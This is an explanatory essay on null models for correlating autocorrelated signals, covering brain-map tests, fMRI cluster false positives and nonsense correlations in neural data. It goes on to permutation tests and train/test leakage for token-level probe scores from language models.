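The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger for closer locations, typically one divided by the distance. The method finds the eigenvectors of the weight matrix, which are spatial patterns ranging from broad to fine, and writes the map as a sum of them with coefficients $c_k$. In the simplest version, it then flips the sign of each coefficient at random. Moran's $I$ depends only on the squares $c_k^2$, so the flips don't change it.

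Sign flips provide limited randomness. A very smooth map may consist almost entirely of two or three broad patterns, and flipping the signs of three patterns gives only $2^3 = 8$ substantially different maps. One of these is nearly the original and another is nearly its negative. The null distribution therefore clusters around a few values, and generating more surrogates only adds near-copies of the same eight maps.

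Koussis and colleagues introduced eigenstrapping, which replaces sign flips with rotations. It uses the geometric eigenmodes of the brain's surface, which resemble the vibration patterns of a drum and range from long to short wavelengths. Modes with similar wavelengths form groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on.

1. Write the map as a sum of modes, each with a coefficient.
2. Rescale the modes within each group so that they count as having the same wavelength.
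3. Apply a random rotation to each group, which mixes its modes with one another.
4. Undo the rescaling and add the mixed modes together, using the original coefficients.

If the coefficients in the first group are 3, 4 and 0, the result is much the same as replacing them with any three numbers whose squares add up to 25, such as 0, 5 and 0. Sign flips would allow only ±3, ±4 and 0. The gap at the medial wall causes no trouble because the modes are calculated for a surface that already has the gap. Adding many randomly mixed modes tends to produce a bell-shaped distribution of values, so an optional last step restores the original distribution.

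| Method | Keeps | Destroys | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Values | Smoothness and position | Locations are exchangeable |
| Spin test | Values, except around the gap; the pattern as a whole | Position on the cortex | The sphere preserves distances; smoothness is similar everywhere |
| BrainSMASH | Variogram, over the distances that fit well | Position and all other structure | One variogram describes the whole map |
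| Moran | Moran's $I$; the size of each pattern's contribution | Signs of the contributions | The map draws on many patterns |
| Eigenstrapping | Variation at each wavelength | Position; shapes that combine several wavelengths | Enough modes to describe the map; smoothness is not too uneven |

Koussis and colleagues illustrated one of these differences by projecting a picture of a face onto the cortex. A spin moves the face and distorts it slightly but preserves its texture, while eigenstrapping replaces it with blotches of similar smoothness. Either method can be suitable for testing a correlation, which depends only on how the values line up. The spin test can't support a claim that a map contains sharp borders or other complex textures, because every surrogate contains them too.

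### Error rates in simulations

To measure false positives, researchers generate pairs of unrelated random smooth maps and count how often a test gives p below 0.05. Markello and Misic (2021) did this for ten methods, two that ignore smoothness and eight that try to preserve it. The first two produced far too many false positives. The other eight were more realistic but also had inflated rates, and their performance varied between analyses.

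Koussis and colleagues used the same approach to test eigenstrapping on 7,000 pairs at seven levels of smoothness, $\alpha$, from 0 for pure noise to 3 for maps dominated by broad patches. NiSpace similarly tested Moran randomization on maps with 200 regions, varying how many patterns the method uses. The table shows both sets of results. With this many pairs, a test with a true rate of 5% should usually show a rate between about 3.6% and 6.4% in the first two columns and between 3.1% and 6.9% in the others.

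| $\alpha$ | Eigenstrapping | Spin test | Moran, 15 patterns | Moran, 100 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 5.7% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 12.3% | 10.4% | 15.2% |

Over all seven levels, eigenstrapping ranged from 2.1% to 5.6% and the spin test from 5.7% to 12.3%. BrainSMASH did much worse, with 29.2% at $\alpha=2$ and 36.3% at $\alpha=3$. Koussis and colleagues suggest that its surrogates are too rough over long distances, which makes the null distribution too narrow. They chose its settings by looking at how well the variograms matched, so checking that a variogram looks about right is not enough. Plotting it out to long distances is useful because the mismatch appeared there.

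The differences are smaller for typical data. NiSpace compared its random maps with real ones and found that most real maps are about as smooth as those with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, where the spin test's excess is only one or two percentage points. The gene maps of Wagstyl and colleagues, which involve the most interpolation, are smoother. Their average Moran's $I$ is 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the $\alpha=3$ maps and 0.06 for another collection of gene maps in the toolbox. They are therefore among the maps for which the tests are least reliable.

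The results for eigenstrapping are good, but they come from its developers, who set the number of modes separately for each level of smoothness, from 2,500 for noise to between 3 and 8 for the smoothest maps. This is legitimate, since users can measure the smoothness of their own maps, but it adds a choice that could go wrong. NiSpace didn't test eigenstrapping, and it uses 15-pattern Moran randomization as its default partly because of benchmarks like its own. Misic is an author of both the 2021 comparison and the eigenstrapping paper, so those two aren't fully independent either. It would be more convincing if an outside group tested all of these methods on the same maps, with settings fixed in advance.

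The spin test's excess false positives come from projecting the cortex onto a sphere. In *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) ran the test on randomly generated maps. It gave 5% false positives at every level of smoothness when the maps were smooth on a sphere, but the rate rose with smoothness when they were smooth on the folded cortex. Inflating the cortex into a sphere stretches some distances and shrinks others, and the rotation moves these distortions to new places, so the surrogates don't quite match the original map's smoothness. Maps whose Moran's $I$ changed more under rotation also tended to have more false positives (a correlation of 0.76).

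Bazinet and colleagues then discarded the 77.5% of 10,000 rotations that distorted distances most, which brought the rate down to 5%. Discarding more pushed it below 5%, probably because the remaining rotations hardly move the map, so the surrogates resemble the original. They warn that the best cut-off may differ in other situations, and that filtering makes real matches easier to miss.

### One correlation with three verdicts

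Koussis and colleagues also tried three methods on real maps. They compared the main pattern of gene expression across the cortex, which accounts for the most variation over all genes, with four other maps. One of the four was a gradient from Neurosynth, a database that combines the results of thousands of fMRI studies. This gradient is the main axis along which the brain areas linked to different mental functions vary.

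| Null model | z | p |
|---|---|---|
| BrainSMASH | 2.55 | 0.008 |
| Spin test | 1.71 | 0.062 |
| Eigenstrapping | 1.14 | 0.39 |

The correlation is the same in all three rows. The z value measures it in standard deviations of the surrogate correlations, so the eigenstrapping null must be a little over twice as wide as the BrainSMASH null. A researcher would report a strong result using only BrainSMASH but no result using only eigenstrapping.

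BrainSMASH's p-value is the least trustworthy here because of its false positive rates in the simulations. The spin test tends to produce too many significant results, yet even its result is not significant at 0.05. So there is little evidence that these two maps match beyond what their smoothness would produce, although a real but moderate relationship remains possible. The other three comparisons were with a measure related to myelin (the fatty coating of nerve fibres), cortical thickness, and the main gradient of functional connectivity. All three were significant under every method, with absolute z values of at least 2.4. Running two or three nulls and reporting all of them takes little extra work. For 1,000 surrogates, computing time ranged from a few minutes for the spin test to several hours for BrainSMASH.

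Even a good null model can give misleading matches with the wrong test statistic. Researchers often ask whether a brain map matches a set of genes, such as those linked to a disease. *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes* (2024) tested such comparisons on simulated maps and gene sets. With some statistics, including the average absolute correlation, certain random maps matched every simulated gene set, even though the surrogates preserved smoothness. These maps tended to correlate clearly with most genes, some positively and some negatively, so any gene set scored high. To claim that a particular set is special, the analyst also needs to compare it with random sets of other genes.

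### Very smooth maps and missed matches

Allowing for smoothness makes real matches harder to detect. With an effective sample size of 10, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and with 5 the threshold rises to about 0.88. Koussis and colleagues simulated pairs with true correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that eigenstrapping detected nearly all of them when the maps were rough. At moderate smoothness it reliably detected only the strong correlations, and detection fell further for the smoothest maps. A better algorithm couldn't fix this, because two maps that each consist of a few broad patches often line up by accident, and you can't tell from the maps alone whether a particular match is accidental.

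Scanning more people doesn't solve this either, because it makes each average map more precise without adding independent locations. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore change the question in *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling*, and treat a population's average map as fixed. If the average maps of cortical thickness and folding depth correlate at 0.16 in 900 people, the correlation will be very close to 0.16 in the next 900, so they think dismissing the correlation as chance is a mistake.

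The proposed alternative is a bootstrap, which draws 900 people at random from the original 900, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average maps and their correlation. It does this 500 times, and the correlation counts as real if the middle 95% of the results excludes zero. The correlation between thickness and folding depth was significant in both hemispheres at every resolution with the bootstrap, but only at about 32,000 points per hemisphere with the spin test and BrainSMASH. With 180 or 500 regions per hemisphere, those two tests gave p-values from 0.062 to 0.230.

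Both methods are sound, but they test different things. The bootstrap tests whether a correlation would recur in other people, and the spin test checks whether it is larger than two unconnected smooth patterns would produce. In some of their simulations, Wang and colleagues generated maps independently and counted pairs that happened to correlate strongly as true matches. That follows from their definition, but it shows why the bootstrap is unsuitable for detecting artifacts. A training artifact can be as repeatable as the brain-age maps were, and a bootstrap would then classify it as real, with a very narrow confidence interval.

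Markello and Misic found that resolution made little difference to the performance of null models. In the thickness example, though, the correlation itself fell from 0.16–0.19 with all points to 0.10–0.14 with averaged regions. Folding depth varies over short distances, so averaging over a region probably removes some of the detail the maps share. A paper that finds a result at only one resolution should also report the results at the others.

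Researchers also disagree about the effect of uneven smoothness. Wang and colleagues argue that it makes the spin test and BrainSMASH too cautious. Koussis and colleagues joined a rough half to a smooth half and found that eigenstrapping's false positive rate stayed near 5% when the halves differed moderately but rose above it when they differed greatly. The methods and definitions differ, so both may be right, but an analyst with a very uneven map can't safely assume that the test is too cautious.

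### When the formula for smooth noise was wrong

Surrogates are slow to compute, and for many years most fMRI software relied on formulas from random field theory instead. Analysts commonly used these formulas to judge whether a cluster of voxels was larger than smooth noise would produce.

Anders Eklund and colleagues tested brain-imaging software on real scans that contained no task. *Spurious Positive Mapping of the Brain?* (Neuroskeptic, 2012) describes an early version of this test, which ran the package SPM8 on scans of nearly 1,500 resting people. Depending on the settings, SPM8 falsely detected significant task-related activity in 1% to 70% of the scans. That study analyzed scans individually, and the main suspected cause of the false positives was autocorrelation over time.

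In the better-known study, *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson drew random groups from resting scans of 499 healthy people and ran about three million group analyses with the three most popular packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. At a family-wise error rate of 5%, one analysis in twenty should have found a cluster, but in the worst cases up to 70% did. For tests on individual voxels, the error rate stayed at or below 5%.

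The formula assumed that the similarity between two voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. In the real scans, similarity persisted over longer distances, and some areas were smoother than others. Both make large clusters more common than the formula predicts. Error rates were much closer to 5% with a preliminary threshold of p < 0.001 than with p < 0.01, which produces big clusters that depend heavily on these long-range similarities.

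Permutation tests had a false positive rate close to 5% when comparing two groups. They were less reliable when testing whether one group's average differed from zero. That test flips the sign of each person's map at random, which is valid only if the noise is symmetric, and in some of the data it wasn't.

The researchers originally wrote in the paper that their results cast doubt on the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the entire literature, but later corrected this to "a number of" studies. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster tests with the loose threshold that caused the worst errors, and that about 13,000 had not corrected for multiple comparisons at all. Strong effects in those 3,500 papers would probably survive a better test, so the number of wrong conclusions among them must be smaller.

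Scott Slotnick objected in 2017 that resting scans are not a proper null, because the resting brain has activity of its own. The objection has some merit for tests of a single group, where resting activity could happen to line up with the timing of the imaginary task in many people at once. It is much weaker for comparisons between two groups, where error rates were also too high, because the groups were random and resting activity should not have differed systematically between them.

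Since then, p < 0.001 has become the usual preliminary threshold, permutation tests have become more common, and AFNI has added a model in which similarity falls off more slowly with distance. Readers of older papers should check which threshold a cluster result used, and also the voxel size, which Mueller and colleagues warned about.

### When the same step shaped both maps

All of these tests measure whether two maps match better than smooth, unrelated maps would. If the same processing step shaped both maps, they are related, and a perfectly calibrated test should give a small p-value. The mistake is to treat that p-value as evidence of a biological link.

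Suppose a researcher compares equal numbers of patients with disease A, patients with disease B, and healthy controls, making one map of A minus controls and another of B minus controls. Even if neither disease affects the brain, the chance features of the control group appear in both maps. If the noise is equally large in all three groups, each map has a variance of two units, one from the patients and one from the controls. The maps share the controls' unit, so their expected correlation is 1/2. The surrogates from a spin test have correlations centred on zero, so unless the maps are very smooth, the test will often wrongly indicate that the two diseases affect the brain in the same places.

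The researcher can solve this by randomizing at an earlier stage, shuffling the group labels among all participants and recomputing both maps from the beginning. The surrogate correlations will then centre on about 0.5, and the real one will look unremarkable. More generally, each surrogate should go through every step that could have created the pattern. In one of their null models, Wagstyl and colleagues rotated the raw tissue samples before interpolating and smoothing, so that the surrogates contain whatever those two steps add.

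Nulls also need to account for known differences between parts of the brain. Maps of chemical tracers, for instance, often have systematically different values in the cortex and deeper structures. If surrogates mix values from the two, any two maps with such an offset can appear to match. NiSpace therefore randomizes the cortex and deeper structures separately by default, although this raises the false positive rate slightly in some conditions.

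Another option is to shuffle people instead of locations. The test in *A simple permutation‐based test of intermodal correspondence* (2021), known as SPICE, correlates each person's two maps and averages the results. It then pairs one person's first map with another person's second map and repeats the calculation. Any pattern common to everyone remains in the shuffled pairs, whether it comes from anatomy, a shared template or a network that works better in some regions than in others. A small p-value therefore means that people who differ from the average in one map tend to differ from it in a related way in the other.

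When Wang and colleagues applied SPICE to thickness and folding depth, they got p = 0.001 in both hemispheres at all three resolutions, including those where the spin test had found no significant association. This rules out a pattern common to all 900 people as the explanation. But both measurements come from the same structural scan and depend on where the software draws the surface of the cortex. If it draws the surface in the wrong place for one person, both of that person's maps could be wrong in the same spot. Shuffling maps between people would break the link between those errors as well as any biological link, so the low p-value could come from either.

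## Testing a signal along a sequence of tokens

As in brain maps, neighbouring token scores tend to be alike, so two unrelated sequences can match over long stretches by chance. Text also has its own problems, because the first token is often extreme, scores may drift between the start and the end of a text, and many texts are short. But researchers can usually collect many texts, and with enough of them there is a test that handles most of these problems.

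### Two unrelated sequences of 400 tokens

Suppose a researcher has two scores for every token of a 400-token response, one from a deception probe and one measuring how improbable each word is, and finds that they correlate at 0.2. Suppose also that both are really just noise, smoothed with a 16-token mean like the one Cunningham and colleagues used. Two smoothed values $k$ tokens apart are averages over windows that share $16-k$ tokens, so their correlation is $1-k/16$, which falls to zero at 16 tokens. The variance formula for brain maps multiplies the autocorrelations of the two sequences. Here they are identical, so

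$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{400}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{15}\left(1-\frac{k}{16}\right)^2\right].$$

The sum is about 4.84 and the bracket about 10.7, so the effective sample size is 400/10.7, or about 37. If the researcher treats the tokens as independent, the calculated standard deviation is 0.05, which puts the correlation of 0.2 four standard deviations from zero (p = 0.00006). The correct standard deviation is about 0.16, which makes z about 1.2 and p about 0.22.

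As with brain maps, the inflation occurs only when both sequences are smooth. A fact-checker's marks are usually smooth because a false claim tends to cover several tokens in a row.

This calculation works because we know exactly how the noise was smoothed. With real scores, the analyst has to estimate the autocorrelation. The slow part of the autocorrelation does the most damage and is the hardest to estimate from a few hundred tokens. Surrogates avoid this estimate, but each way of making them has its own weaknesses on text.

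### Neurons that appeared to track rewards

According to The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported in a satirical 2021 study that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Firing rates and prices both change slowly, and two slowly changing series often correlate by chance, which statisticians call a nonsense correlation.

The same error can affect serious findings. In a common experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions and learns which one is more likely to bring a reward. Its running estimates of the reward from each action are called action values. Several studies had reported that 10% to 40% of neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent an action value. They counted a neuron if its firing correlated with exactly one of the two estimates.

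Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated such an experiment and added 20,000 artificial neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk. These neurons had no connection to the task, yet the standard test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons. Chance would produce just under 10%, since each neuron gets two tests at the 5% level. The test also identified 42% of the simulated neurons that did encode action values.

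The researchers got similar results when they compared recordings of real neurons from unrelated experiments with the simulated action values. The test picked out 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats.

Doubling the number of trial blocks did not lower the error rate. A random walk keeps drifting, so the extra trials add little independent information, but the test lowers its threshold as if every new trial were independent. If token scores drift in this way, using a longer text won't lower the error rate either.

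Comparing each neuron with action values from other sessions did work. A neuron that represents an action value should correlate better with the values from its own session than with those from a different day. Random-walk neurons passed this test at the chance rate. The test was also less sensitive, detecting 29% of true action-value neurons instead of 42%. In earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, it reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%, when about 2% would pass by chance.

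Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded that the claim still needed evidence, not that it was false. A later paper, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, accepts that slow fluctuations make action-value neurons hard to identify but argues that action-value signals do exist in several brain areas.

### Swapping marks between texts

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared ten methods on simulated recordings and found that this one, which he calls session permutation, was among the few that kept false positives under control. For token scores, the equivalent is to exchange annotations between texts:

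1. Collect several responses of the same kind, with a probe's scores and a fact-checker's marks for each.
2. In each response, subtract the average score of the unmarked tokens from that of the marked ones. Average these differences over all responses.
3. Shuffle the sets of marks among the responses, so that token 50 of one response gets the mark from token 50 of another, and recompute the average.
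4. Repeat this many times and calculate the p-value as before.

The main advantage of swapping is that the surrogates keep any effect of position. Suppose a probe's scores rise steadily through every response, and models tend to make their mistakes late. The marked tokens will then have higher scores even if the probe can't detect errors. After a swap, the marks are still late and the scores still rise, so the surrogates show the same difference and the p-value isn't small. The surrogates also keep a high score at the first token.

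Harris recommends at least five sessions. Five sessions can be paired in 120 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. An analyst with only one annotated response can adapt the method Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used for each neuron and compare the response's scores with marks from many other texts.

Swapping marks between texts works badly when the texts are too different. Marks from a 600-token essay don't fit a 200-token list, and even with equal lengths, a span that covers a sentence in one text may cover half of a table in another. Restricting swaps to texts of similar length and format reduces the problem. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026) uses a similar restriction with company records. One of its null models swaps whole histories of actions between companies, and a stricter version swaps them only between companies with similar overall activity.

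It is also important to compute the difference within each response. If the analyst pooled all tokens first, medical answers with both high scores and many errors could produce a match even if every high score were on the wrong words. The match would be evidence that scores are higher in responses that contain errors, but not that they identify where the errors are.

A swap cannot separate two properties that occur together, either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also simulated an animal that learned without computing any action values, and gave it neurons that encoded only its probability of choosing an action. This probability correlated with the action values that the researchers estimated from the animal's choices and rewards. The standard test therefore classified 38% of the neurons as action-value neurons, for reasons unrelated to drift. Likewise, if false names are usually improbable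 words, a detector of improbable words will pass the text-swap test as a detector of false names.

If the experimenter controls one of the sequences, for instance by choosing at random which sentences of a text to falsify, the analyst can repeat the random choice many times and use the new choices as surrogates. Harris found this the most reliable method. The method is harder to apply in conversations, where each user message depends on the model's previous reply. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, address the same difficulty in experiments where the stimuli depend on the subject's earlier behavior.

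### Shifting the marks along one text

When no comparable texts are available, the analyst can shift all the marks by the same random number of places, wrapping those that pass the end back to the beginning. Koussis and colleagues point out that this circular shift is the counterpart of the spin test. It keeps the marks' values and order but breaks their alignment with the scores.

Short shifts don't break the alignment enough. If both sequences are smooth over 16 tokens, moving one by three tokens hardly changes their correlation. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) showed the effect in recordings of electrical brain activity from 121 people who listened to a story. A model reconstructed features of the speech, such as its changing loudness, from the recordings. A null distribution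 for "no relationship" should be centred on zero, but in five-second windows the surrogate correlations from circular shifts were above zero on average, and their distribution had a second peak at high values.

This problem is worse with language models because their activations don't depend on later text, so a probe can respond to a false claim only during or after it. If the probe's scores peak ten tokens late, shifting the marks ten tokens later gives a better match than the real alignment. The analyst can correct for a known delay in advance, or take the best match over delays of 0 to 15 tokens, as long as every surrogate gets the same treatment.

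Excluding short shifts solves most of this problem, but it may leave few independent shifts. Loudness is autocorrelated over about 2.5 seconds, so Geirnaert and colleagues calculate that 100 independent shifts would require more than four minutes of speech. In the 400-token example, shifts spaced 16 tokens apart give only 24 surrogates, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/25, or 0.04.

The minimum distance may have only a modest effect when the signal is strong. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* tested whether companies' actions predict later changes and got an AUROC of 0.658. Its null models averaged between 0.501 and 0.531, with higher values when short shifts were allowed. None of the 400 surrogates from any null reached 0.658, so all the p-values were the same. But the excess over the null average ranged from 0.127 to 0.157, so the choice of null matters when reporting the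 effect size.

Joining the end of a text to its beginning causes another problem. Suppose the analyst shifts the scores instead of the marks, and they rise from 1 to 5 over the text. Every shifted sequence then has a sudden drop from 5 to 1 somewhere in the middle, and a high first token may land in the middle too. The real sequence has neither feature, so it isn't exchangeable with its surrogates. Harris found that circular shifts gave many more false positives than linear shifts, which avoid the join:

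1. Choose a maximum shift $N$, and cut $N$ tokens from each end of the marks.
2. Compare the remaining marks with the scores at the same positions, then with the scores $1, 2, \dots, N$ places earlier and later.
3. Count how many of these $2N+1$ alignments match at least as well as the real one, including the real one itself. Call the count $m$.
4. Reject the null hypothesis at level $\alpha$ if $m \le \alpha(N+1)$.

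With $N=19$ and a 5% level, the real alignment has to show a stronger relationship than all 38 shifted ones. In 1,000 simulations of each kind, this happened by chance 2.7% of the time for a variable that switched between two values and 2.9% for a continuous one. When there was a true relationship, the test detected it in 100% of simulations for the switching variable and 89% for the continuous one. The test's false positive rate is guaranteed only if the shifted sequence is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on position. A steady rise in scores across all texts violates this condition. Harris got only 1.9% false positives in one example with a nonstationary shifted sequence, but this doesn't guarantee a low rate in other cases.

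Sentence boundaries can bias either version. Fact-checkers usually mark whole clauses or sentences, and probe scores often change at full stops. A shifted mark starts in the middle of a sentence, so the real marks may fit the scores better only because they line up with the punctuation. Shifting the marks by whole sentences keeps them lined up, but only approximately, because sentences differ in length.

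### Randomizing phases

Any sequence of $T$ scores can be written as an average plus a sum of waves of different frequencies:

$$s_t = \bar s + \sum_f A_f \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi f t}{T} + \phi_f\right).$$

The amplitudes $A_f$ determine the autocorrelation, and the phases $\phi_f$ determine where the peaks fall. Phase randomization keeps every amplitude, draws new phases at random, and adds the waves together again. Unlike shifting, it can generate any number of surrogates from one short text. Koussis and colleagues describe eigenstrapping as the equivalent for brain surfaces.

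Token scores violate the method's assumptions in several ways. A sudden jump at the start of a false claim exists only because many waves line up at that point, so randomizing their phases turns it into gentle bumps. The surrogates also look statistically the same forwards and backwards, whereas real scores may jump at a claim and then fade. Finally, the surrogates are stationary, so their autocorrelation is nearly the same everywhere, but Lubana and colleagues found that the autocorrelation of language-model activations differs between the beginning and later parts of a text.

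An extreme score on the first token can make the surrogates invalid. Suppose the first score is 30, as a massive activation could make it, and the other 399 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The first token contributes $30^2 = 900$ to the sum of squares, and the others contribute about 399. A single spike contains every frequency equally, so randomization turns it into white noise spread over the whole text. This noise makes up about 69% of each surrogate's variance, which makes the null distribution far too narrow. The analyst should remove the first token and any template tokens before using this method.

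The ends of the text cause a milder version of the same problem. The waves repeat after $T$ tokens, so the method treats the last token as a neighbour of the first. If their scores differ a lot, the jump between them adds roughness to every surrogate. Harris found that this inflated false positives much more than linear shifting did.

A variant called IAAFT also restores the original distribution of values. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) uses five rounds, alternately restoring the original frequencies and the original values. This keeps the distribution of surrogate values from becoming bell-shaped, but it doesn't restore sharp boundaries or make the smoothness vary with position.

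### Shuffling blocks

Block permutation cuts the scores into blocks and shuffles the blocks, keeping the order within each one. This preserves spikes and sharp edges inside a block but breaks the connection between neighbours at every cut, so short blocks lose too much of the autocorrelation. In the 400-token example, the correlation of 0.2 would have a z value of about 2.2 with four-token blocks, about 1.4 with 16-token blocks and about 1.3 with 50-token blocks, close to the correct 1.2.

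Long blocks can be arranged in only a few ways. Eight blocks of 50 tokens have 40,320 possible orders, which is plenty, but four blocks of 100 have only 24. Cutting at paragraph breaks is better than cutting mid-sentence. Shuffling blocks of any length destroys trends that run through the whole text, so a probe whose scores rise with position will seem to match anything else that becomes more common towards the end. Removing the average trend over many texts before shuffling helps reduce this problem.

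All of these methods rearrange scores the model has already produced. Shuffling the paragraphs and running the model again would be a different experiment, because every activation would depend on a new context. Even one extra token at the start can change a result. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes software that accidentally added the beginning-of-text token twice for a Mistral model. With the duplicate token, a probe had an AUROC of 0.534, about chance. Fixing the error changed both the score and the choice of layer.

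### Choosing between them

Geirnaert and colleagues applied shuffling, circular shifts, phase randomization and a form of swapping to the same recordings and got four visibly different null distributions. They argue that no method is generally best, because each tests a different null hypothesis. To test whether the brain tracks this particular speech, they prefer to compare the reconstruction with a real segment from elsewhere in the story. Unlike a shifted or phase-randomized copy, a different segment has its own frequencies and rhythm, so the null distribution includes the natural variation in speech.

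They also show why a high correlation means little without such a comparison. Among eight speech features, loudness fluctuations between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second had one of the highest correlations, even though they contain hardly any information about what the speaker is saying. These fluctuations are almost a pure wave, which is easy to match once the timing is roughly right. A heavily smoothed token score can produce a high correlation for a similar reason.

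For text, swapping between documents is better than taking a segment from elsewhere in the same document, because scores depend on position. It is reasonable to also run a linear shift when the texts are long enough, and to keep phase and block surrogates as fallbacks.

Geirnaert and colleagues also offer a way to manage with few surrogates. They transform each surrogate correlation $r_i$ and estimate the spread from the results:

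$$z_i = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r_i}{1-r_i}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 .$$

They then assume a normal distribution with mean zero and this variance. In the 400-token example, $\hat\sigma$ would be about 0.16, so a positive correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.26 to be significant at the 5% level. Three to five minutes of recording were enough for accurate thresholds. The method can also produce p-values below $1/(n+1)$, but very small ones are accurate only if the normal distribution holds far into the tails, which a few dozen surrogates can't check.

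### What researchers have tried on token scores

Recent studies of language models use randomization, but mostly for other questions. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) shuffles the training labels 100 times and builds a new probe direction each time, which tests whether the direction is informative but not whether the right tokens score high. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) changes one token of a prompt at a time and compares the model's answers before and after. It shuffles the answers between the two groups 500 times, without shifting anything along the text. (Its code computes the p-value as $k/B$, without the extra 1.) *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is closer to the present question. It found that the signal along a latent's direction lasts longer across tokens in natural documents than in a shuffled control,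 so autocorrelation affects individual latents too.

Shift, phase, block and text-swap nulls are therefore still a proposed way to test where token scores are high. The reasoning carries over from neuroscience, but the error rates may differ. An analyst can easily measure them by pairing the scores of one text with the marks of an unrelated text, running the planned test, and repeating this for a few thousand pairs. About 5% should give a p-value below 0.05. If 20% do, the method doesn't suit those scores. This check works well for the shift, phase and block tests, but it isn't informative for the text-swap test, which builds its null from the same kind of pairing.

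### Leakage between neighbouring moments

Autocorrelation can also inflate scores on held-out data. If a researcher trains a probe on a random 80% of tokens and tests it on the rest, nearly every test token has close neighbours in the training set. The probe can do well by recognizing the passage instead of the property.

This mistake is central to a dispute about language models and the brain. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues used the activations of 43 models to predict brain recordings of people reading or listening to language. GPT2-XL did best, and models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting the recordings. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain works by predicting words. Even untrained networks did surprisingly well, which suggested that the architecture was in some way brain-like.

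In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data, focusing on an experiment in which people read short passages one sentence at a time. The original study had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain signals close together in time are similar whatever the person is reading. To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a model with no information about language. It gives similar vectors to moments close together in the same passage and unrelated vectors to different passages. With random splits, this model predicted the brain signals better than GPT2-XL did.

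Holding out whole passages almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers had scored best under random splits, but the middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one part of the experiment and −0.76 in the other. Leakage therefore inflates some scores more than others, which can reverse comparisons between layers or models.

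*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more models and all three original data sets. With random splits, the model without language accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one data set, over 50% in another and nearly all of it in the third. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, its score fell to zero, as its design guarantees. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly higher, so leakage did not fully explain GPT2-XL's performance.

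Much of the remaining score overlaps with simple features. Position, word rate and, for one data set, fixed word vectors together accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in each data set. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 98% of what the untrained network explained. The 2024 paper describes how an untrained network can contain such information. One of the network's early layers turns random inputs into outputs with a positive average, so the sum of the activations across all the words in a sentence grows with the sentence's length.

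Removing everything that correlates with position may also remove real language processing, so these percentages don't show that over 80% of the match is an artifact. In some of the experiments, sentences had similar structures, so a word's position was related to its grammatical role and to how much of the meaning a reader had already built up. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of position from those of language processing.

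In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed about the random splits but warned against extending the criticism to the whole field. Many other groups had held out continuous stretches or entire stories, and some had found the link with next-word prediction in larger samples, including one with fMRI data from 100 people. Hadidi and colleagues' own survey supports this, since only one of 28 studies that used other data sets had split at random. Their conclusion also became more cautious. The 2025 preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed interesting connections on the three data sets "largely" to fragile methods and confounds, while the published paper attributes "some apparent alignment" to them.

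The case against random splits is convincing, and the link with next-word prediction doesn't hold on the original data without them. Whether it holds in general is still open, though results from larger studies tend to support it. What such a link would reveal about the brain is a separate question. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted brain activity in Mandarin, English and French speakers, but that measures of word prediction and information compression didn't explain which layers predicted it best.

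### Splitting by document

For probes, the rule is to put every token of a document on the same side of the split. Holding out a continuous stretch of each document isn't enough, as Harris's simulations show. He tried to predict a behavioural variable from unrelated neural activity in the same session and counted how often the prediction on held-out trials beat a simple average:

| Held-out trials | Variable with two values | Continuous variable |
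|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous blocks | 54% | 92% |
| Later than all training trials | 1% | 61% |

Slow drifts last longer than a block, so a chance relationship in one part of a session often continues into the next. The equivalent in a text is a topic or system prompt that affects everything after it.

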